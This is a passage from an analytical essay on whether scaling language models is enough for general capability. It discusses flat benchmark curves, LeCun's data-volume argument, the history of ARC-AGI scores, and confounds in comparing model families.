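nost accepted the first three steps and doubted the last. If one more tenfold increase in scale brings a noticeable gain, the argument matters now, but if it takes a hundred such increases, the argument has no practical consequence. Gwern's evidence for the last step was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In reply, nost pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller but had further training on each task. Larger models, on this view, mostly make existing abilities more reliable. (nost later stopped endorsing some of the post's claims and added notes to a few of them.) Flat curves bear on the same step, since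 they show the loss falling while a particular score stays put.

The *any-compute* claim also counts reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering, such as a long chain of thought. AI companies' spending fits this version, though a company can spend heavily on a method without believing it is enough. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how OpenAI put its effort into post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

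If a score stays flat as parameters grow but rises with more training text, this weakens only the claim that adding parameters is enough. If only reasoning training raises the score, this also weakens the claim that scaling up pretraining is enough.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now heads AMI Labs, said in a Paris lecture on 16 September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He favours systems that build an internal representation of their surroundings and predict how it will change.

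IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives LeCun's comparison of the data that language models and children take in. A typical model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that a small child has taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from text. He says models trained only on text therefore lack a grounded sense of physics, causation and space.

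LeCun's comparison counts bytes, but much of what the eye sends to the brain is repetitive. Children who are blind from birth also learn to reason about causes. The test results in earlier sections give his argument mixed support. Larger language models did get better at everyday cause and effect. Most of the 112 models that Luo and colleagues tested on videos of poured liquid did badly, even though they accept images as well as text. Training on pictures, at least in the forms tried so far, doesn't reliably give models the understanding that LeCun says text leaves out.

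His argument about supply may be stronger. He says 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good-quality text, but even with that much, developers could run out between 2026 and 2032. The pretraining claim could then be true in principle, but developers would not have enough text to act on it.

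### Flat so far, flat for good

Scores on Word in Context, MMLU and "navigate" were all flat across some range of models and later rose, so a flat stretch can't prove a permanent limit. Wei and colleagues called the flat BIG-Bench tasks candidates for future emergence. They also warned that some abilities may never appear, especially for tasks very unlike the training data, and that others may appear but level off too low to be useful.

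A flat stretch should still move an undecided observer slightly towards believing in a permanent limit. For illustration, suppose an ability has a 50% chance of never appearing and, if it does appear, is equally likely to do so in any of the ten tenfold steps from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute. Chance-level scores up to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would rule out about 3.5 of the ten steps and raise the probability that the ability never appears to 61% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65)). Chance-level scores up to PaLM 540B's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would raise it to 64%.

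We can't use the tasks where scores later rose to estimate how often flat curves rise, because researchers write papers about surprising improvements and seldom go back to tasks where nothing has changed. To estimate the rate fairly, we would need scores from current models on all 45 tasks that were flat in 2022.

### What one flat task could refute

If scale is enough for general capability, it must be enough for every ordinary human ability, so one real exception would refute the claim. A flat curve counts as an exception only if it meets several conditions.

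A flat curve is evidence against the claim that scale alone is enough only if the test measures the ability in question. In a few-shot test, a model has to infer the task from the prompt before it can do it, and nost notes that GPT-3's developers used poor prompts for Word in Context. A model may therefore score at chance because it misunderstood the task. The same problem can make a rising curve overstate how much the ability improves with scale, because larger models are better at inferring the task. nost's remedy was to train each model on the task first, much as an experimenter puts food at the end of a maze to give a mouse a reason to show what it knows.

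A flat curve also counts against scale only if models score below people to begin with. On the causal-judgement test, most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested already matched the average person, so scale had no gap to close between them and typical people. The human score used for comparison can also be higher than a typical person's. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, groups of people collectively solved every puzzle, but the average person solved 60%. A model that scored 60% would match a typical person but fall 40 points below the advertised human score.

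The models must span a wide range of sizes. The GPT-3 family covers a 1,400-fold range of parameter counts, while the Gemma 3 models whose scores plateau on BBEH's causal task cover less than a sevenfold range.

None of the flat results in earlier sections meets all these conditions. The closest is probably Joshi and colleagues' test with invented events, where models had to infer a cause from texts about what would have happened without it. Its correct answers are beyond dispute because the researchers built them into the test. But the models came from one family and spanned only a tenfold range of sizes, and the test was probably too short to detect a modest gain. The *Caliper* results looked nearly flat across families, yet scores on the renamed questions rose with size within the Qwen2.5 family.

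Even a perfectly flat curve covers only the model sizes tested, so it can't rule out improvement in larger models. But scale alone could be enough in theory and still be impractical. BLOOM's recall of rare facts improved with size, but if the trend that Kandpal and colleagues found continued, a model would have to be thousands of times larger to match people.

### How models came to solve the ARC puzzles

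When models solve a task on which performance was once flat, scale alone may not be the reason. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a good test case, because performance on it was flat for every model in the 2022 list and models now solve nearly all of it.

François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019. Each shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several blue shapes and the second contains only the largest. Every cell must be right, and the solver gets two attempts. Even if the solver knew that the answer was a 3 × 3 grid, ten colours would allow 10⁹ possible answers, so the chance of guessing correctly is practically zero.

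The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize runs competitions on the puzzles, and its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the scores from GPT-3 to the first version of OpenAI's o3, except those for o1 and the competition entry. The o1 score is from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Vahdati and colleagues report the scores for the competition entry and Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude Opus 5 score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Gemini 3.1 Pro score is from AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), an unofficial listing of verified results.

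| System | Year | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | Much larger pretrained model |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | Later general model, size undisclosed |
| o1-preview and o1 | 2024 | Up to 32% | Reasoning training |
| ARChitects (competition entry) | 2024 | 53.5% | Extra training on each new puzzle |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 2024 | 75.7% | Further reasoning training, with ARC puzzles |
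| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 2024 | 87.5% | 172 times the compute while answering |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 93.0% | Undisclosed mixture |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 97.5% | Undisclosed mixture |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | Undisclosed mixture |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

Greater pretraining scale by itself barely raised scores here. GPT-4, like GPT-3, scored close to zero, even though Epoch AI says OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT. The score rose by about 70 points with o3, which combined new methods with a much smaller increase in training compute. Epoch AI lists o3 among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, though this probably refers to the version OpenAI released in April 2025, not the one ARC Prize had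 tested.

We can measure the effect of answering-time compute more directly by comparing runs of the same model. The two o3 rows in the table differ only in how many samples the model drew for each puzzle. Drawing more samples raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On 400 public puzzles the gain was 8.7 points, more than sampling error would easily explain. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a second comparison in *ARC Prize 2025*. The company Poetiq wrapped Gemini 3 Pro in a program that makes the model propose a solution, check it and revise it. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

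Very small networks can also solve some of the puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly revising a draft answer. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and scores 20%. It starts from random values for every puzzle and spends about 20 minutes looking for the simplest description that reproduces the example grids, then uses that description to fill in the missing grid. Neither network has any pretraining. Both solve only puzzles of this kind, so their scores are weak evidence about general capability, but they show that a model can beat GPT-4o on ARC without being large or training on a large collection of text.

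Pretraining still matters for the general models. Chollet and colleagues argue that loops like Poetiq's work only if the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the subject. More attempts can't explain the latest scores. Vahdati and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle, while the o3 preview's best result cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle. They attribute the saving largely to fewer parallel attempts, so the newer model must have been more capable before it started each puzzle.

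Some of that preparation may have been practice on ARC itself. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that Gemini's training data included plenty of ARC material, but they can't tell how much this raised its score.

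ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder puzzles, so it offers a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24 points lower on it than on ARC-AGI-1, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed to 7 points for Claude Opus 5. The scores don't show whether the newer model is better at unfamiliar puzzles or has seen more puzzles like these.

ARC Prize concluded from o3 that training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data "is not enough". The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the puzzles were solved another way, because nobody has trained a GPT-3-style model large enough to find out whether it would eventually have succeeded.

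The claim that more compute of any kind is enough fits the ARC history better, since compute spent on reasoning did raise the scores. But researchers first had to invent the methods that made the extra compute useful. ARC is therefore also evidence against this claim if "scale" means adding compute while keeping the methods the same. If "scale" includes every new method that uses compute, almost no result could count against the claim.

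### Newer models are not simply larger

The same difficulty affects any comparison between an old model and a new one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many tasks, such as coding. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods then improved post-training so much that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining to match what previously took about $200 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

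Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier pattern. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may be an exception. Even so, a plot of scores against release dates for these years does not show how scores change with scale.

Suppose an old, small model scores 5% on a test and a new, large model with reasoning training scores 75%. If the small model would have scored 70% with the same training, size added little. But if the ability needs both size and reasoning training, the small model might have stayed at 5% with the training, and the large one might have scored 5% without it. To tell these cases apart, we would also need scores for a small model with reasoning training and a large one without it. Frontier models also differ in their training text and in how long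 they reason, and developers often don't publish the models' sizes.

When models score near the maximum on a test, their scores no longer distinguish them. AnotherWrapper lists both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, though Flash costs less than a tenth as much to use.

### What one family of models can show

Comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way avoids much of this confusion. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used them to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute, then extended the trend to GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the trend. More pretraining was therefore still improving scores on the tests used, even while most developers were putting their effort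 elsewhere.

Models in the same family can differ in more than parameter count. The LaMDA family supplied several of the best-known emergent curves, but according to Wei and colleagues' list of models, its 29-billion-parameter member trained on 132 billion tokens and its 137-billion-parameter member on 674 billion. Between those two models, parameters and training text each grew about fivefold and compute grew 24-fold, so a jump in scores could come from either more parameters or more text. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so that family is a cleaner test of parameter count alone.

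A curve from one model family also applies only to models built and trained the same way, so a flat one can't show that scale never helps with a task. A rise in a single family is enough to show that scale can help. In Amharic, Qwen 3's scores on the proverb test stayed near chance at every size, while Gemma 3's rose. The Pythia models' MMLU scores looked flat until researchers gave all the models the same practice questions.

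A model family's curve would also look flatter than it should if its small models were trained on text written by a larger model, because they would score higher than their own size and compute could explain. Epoch AI points out that developers can train small models this way, and asks whether the larger model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total.
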